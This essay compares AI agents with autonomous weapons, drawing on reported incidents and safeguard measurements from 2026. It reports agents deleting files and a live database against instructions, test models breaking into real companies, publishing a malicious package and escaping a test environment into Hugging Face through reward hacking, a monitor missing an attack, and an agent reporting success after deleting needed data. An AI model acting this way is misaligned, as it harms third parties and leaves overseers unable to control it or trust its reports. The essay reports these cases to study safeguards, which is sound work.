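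The story comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, and TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* calls the file deletion alleged. If the story is accurate, the developer had stated the limit in words, but the computer's permissions did not enforce it. Files would also have been deleted at more than 450 a second, too fast for anyone to prevent much of the damage by cancelling the process.

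AI agents can also lose a limit partway through a task, which should not happen to a Harpy. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes how the agent OpenClaw purged emails belonging to a safety director at Meta. The user had told it to wait for approval but said it lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation. The paper also describes an agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

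*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collects 207 reports of agents damaging or leaking files, some of them demonstrations of possible attacks. Agents overwrote files in 44% of the reports, deleted them in 39%, and leaked secrets in the rest. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. As with the missile strikes, these reports don't show how often failures happen.

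### A real company with a fictional name

The most serious incidents took place in tests of hacking ability. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, testers hide a piece of information on a simulated computer system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Testers often run these exercises without the safeguards included in public versions of a model.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs searched. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look.

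In four of the six runs, the fictional target company had the same name as a real one. The model had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one and attacked it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar accident with one of its own models at the same testing partner, where a fictional target's name matched a real website's domain.

The closest weapons case is probably the Harpoon missile that hit the freighter Jag Vivek. There too, people had chosen a particular target but had not made sure that nothing else was within the missile's reach.

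In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. This was more like a landmine, because the model chose the package and where to publish it but not the victims, which included a security company it had no information about.

In the remaining incident, a model could not reach its intended target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's system. This resembles a loitering munition searching a valley that the radar has already left. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) provides better evidence for the pattern. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised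 message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers on unrelated companies' services.

A munition on the "go for broke" schedule also lowers its standards late in a search, but it stays in its search area, whereas OpenAI's agents widened the search themselves. In some of their recorded reasoning, the agents noted that Hugging Face was probably outside the intended scope, but the attack continued. OpenAI attributes much of this to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by means its developers did not intend. The search model does not cover this, because it assumes every wrong attack is a recognition error. A more accurate test for telling Hugging Face from a simulated target would not have helped an agent that had already identified it correctly.

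Anthropic at first described its own incidents mainly as mistakes about what was real. In September, it reported a fourth incident, dating from January, and revised that view. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company with the fictional name was real, but attacked it after treating it as a permitted target because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. Just as a vehicle's outline doesn't show who is inside, neither fact shows that anyone had authorised an attack.

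### Real flaws and ordinary bugs

Searches for security flaws provide better data on failures, because people check many of the results. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Early in 2026, LWN reported his estimate that only one in 20 or 30 of curl's security reports described a real flaw, down from one in six. People were sending AI-written reports in the hope of a reward, and curl stopped offering rewards on 1 February.

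By April the problem had reversed. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that nearly all were prepared with AI, and that 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. Better models probably contributed to the change. The end of the rewards may have contributed too, since people hoping for easy money had less reason to submit reports. The figures aren't enough to determine how much each factor mattered.

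In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 findings that it classed as vulnerabilities. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdict:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Only 11% belonged to the class the scanner had assigned them. That looks far worse than the 94.2% accuracy on Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for its wider search of open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed.

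The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the confirmed findings include flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. At curl, 41 of the 45 findings, or 91%, pointed to a real problem of some kind. The scanner was good at finding flaws but poor at judging which ones were vulnerabilities. The curl project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of these findings might have qualified a year earlier.

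The same weakness appeared in May. By then, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. A munition with this fault would reliably tell vehicles from barns but mistake too many other vehicles for radar trucks.

These errors did limited harm because the scanner could only send reports. The curl maintainers spent several days on them, but got 41 real problems to fix. The completely wrong finding came with a recommendation to replace sound code with a version that would have created the flaw it warned about. If the scanner had been able to change curl's code without review, it could have made curl less secure.

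But such review is slow. Outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates on the dashboard by November, and maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. A company unwilling to accept this delay might be tempted to let the agent apply its own fixes, much as an army facing jamming is tempted to let a munition choose its own targets.

### Asking, logging and undoing

Unlike a Harpy, an agent can ask what the user meant by "old", and it can receive and respond to information that nobody expected it to need. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often.

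An agent may not ask for clarification even when it can. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test that told Gemini 3 Flash to archive one file and then permanently delete every file and folder in a documents directory. The model deleted everything without asking, including the archive it had just made, and reported success. It had followed the instruction exactly, but most people would have checked before deleting an archive they had just been told to make.

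A model that stops an attack once will not necessarily stop again. The model that had scanned 9,000 targets stopped its attack when it identified the system it had entered as real. But it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's replays from points in the same run.

A bigger advantage is that AI agents' records can survive an incident. A munition usually destroys its own records when it explodes, whereas Anthropic could search about 481 million past transcripts for further incidents. Without them, some of the break-ins might never have been discovered, since the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed them. Complete records also make it easier to decide who is responsible, such as a user who worded the instruction badly or a company that left permissions too wide.

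A record of a model's reasoning does not always reliably explain its actions. Anthropic's July account relied heavily on what the models had written about being in a simulation. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Whether anyone can undo a mistake depends on the action. A bank can reopen an honest customer's account, though the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Nobody can make a password secret again after an agent has published it. In the September deletion, the agent also destroyed the stored history the developer needed to restore the files. Another agent reportedly erased the finished edit of a television series weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

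### What the safeguards caught

User approval is the obvious safeguard, and the best measurements of it come from Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing it. Claude Code used to ask users by default before running most commands. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would take over for most users. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine requests.

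| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) |
| Blocked by the check but approved by the tester | 800 |
| Blocked by the tester but allowed by the check | 6 |

The testers did little better than the careless operator in the valley, who rejected 10% of the lookalikes. They also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more requests. This decline is consistent with research on automation bias. Adding a person to the automated check achieved little, because the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check had missed.

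The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But real users approve 97% of these requests, which suggests many of them don't read closely either. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

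In an earlier evaluation, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user said as permission. A request to tidy up some code, for example, does not necessarily authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history.

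False alarms matter less here than in the accounts example. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then among 10,000 actions the check would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and forty harmless ones. Most of its blocks would be wrong, but the agent would usually only have to try again by a different route.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections may be matters of taste, so these figures do not measure how many errors users catch. There is still a good reason to have users decide at the planning stage. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* points out that a system can require approval for an exact command without being able to tell which files the command will delete. A user who approves that command has again approved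 a class of things rather than particular files. If the agent first lists the files, or the fourteen or fifteen accounts, the user can choose exactly which ones to include.

Narrow permissions should prevent only some of the harm when an agent strays. Of the 207 reports of file damage and leaks, 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on, which strict confinement to the project might have prevented, but confinement would not have helped with the other 58%. Many users also loosen permissions. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a permission request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

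Anthropic also requires an agent to stop and hand control back to the user after the automated check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The company has not published the effect of this limit. It counts only blocked actions, so an agent closing honest accounts with the check's approval would never reach it. A limit on completed actions would suit a search mandate better. If the bank's agent had to stop after five closures, it would on average have closed three or four honest accounts and one or two fraudulent ones. A clerk who reviewed those five would almost certainly find a mistake before the agent closed more accounts.

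After the break-ins, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asked its testing partners to state what is in and out of scope. It also asked them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), and to confirm that each task has a solution. The last request addresses the problem of searching for something that isn't there. Armies could do the same by confirming that a radar is still in place before they launch.

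Stating the scope does not by itself keep agents within it. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, the instructions listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the internet access they had for downloading tools. Models from two companies took unsanctioned actions on real outside services. Anthropic later simulated parts of its own incidents, including an exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. In that exercise, the model that had published the harmful package took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These results may not carry over to real systems, but 30% is a high rate for an agent that someone might leave running overnight.

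Monitoring can catch failures that instructions don't prevent, provided the agent's account doesn't mislead the monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors reads a model's reasoning after the event. When the company tested it on the incident with the harmful package, it raised no alarm because the model's reasoning led it to classify the whole environment as simulated. The automated check in Claude Code, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.
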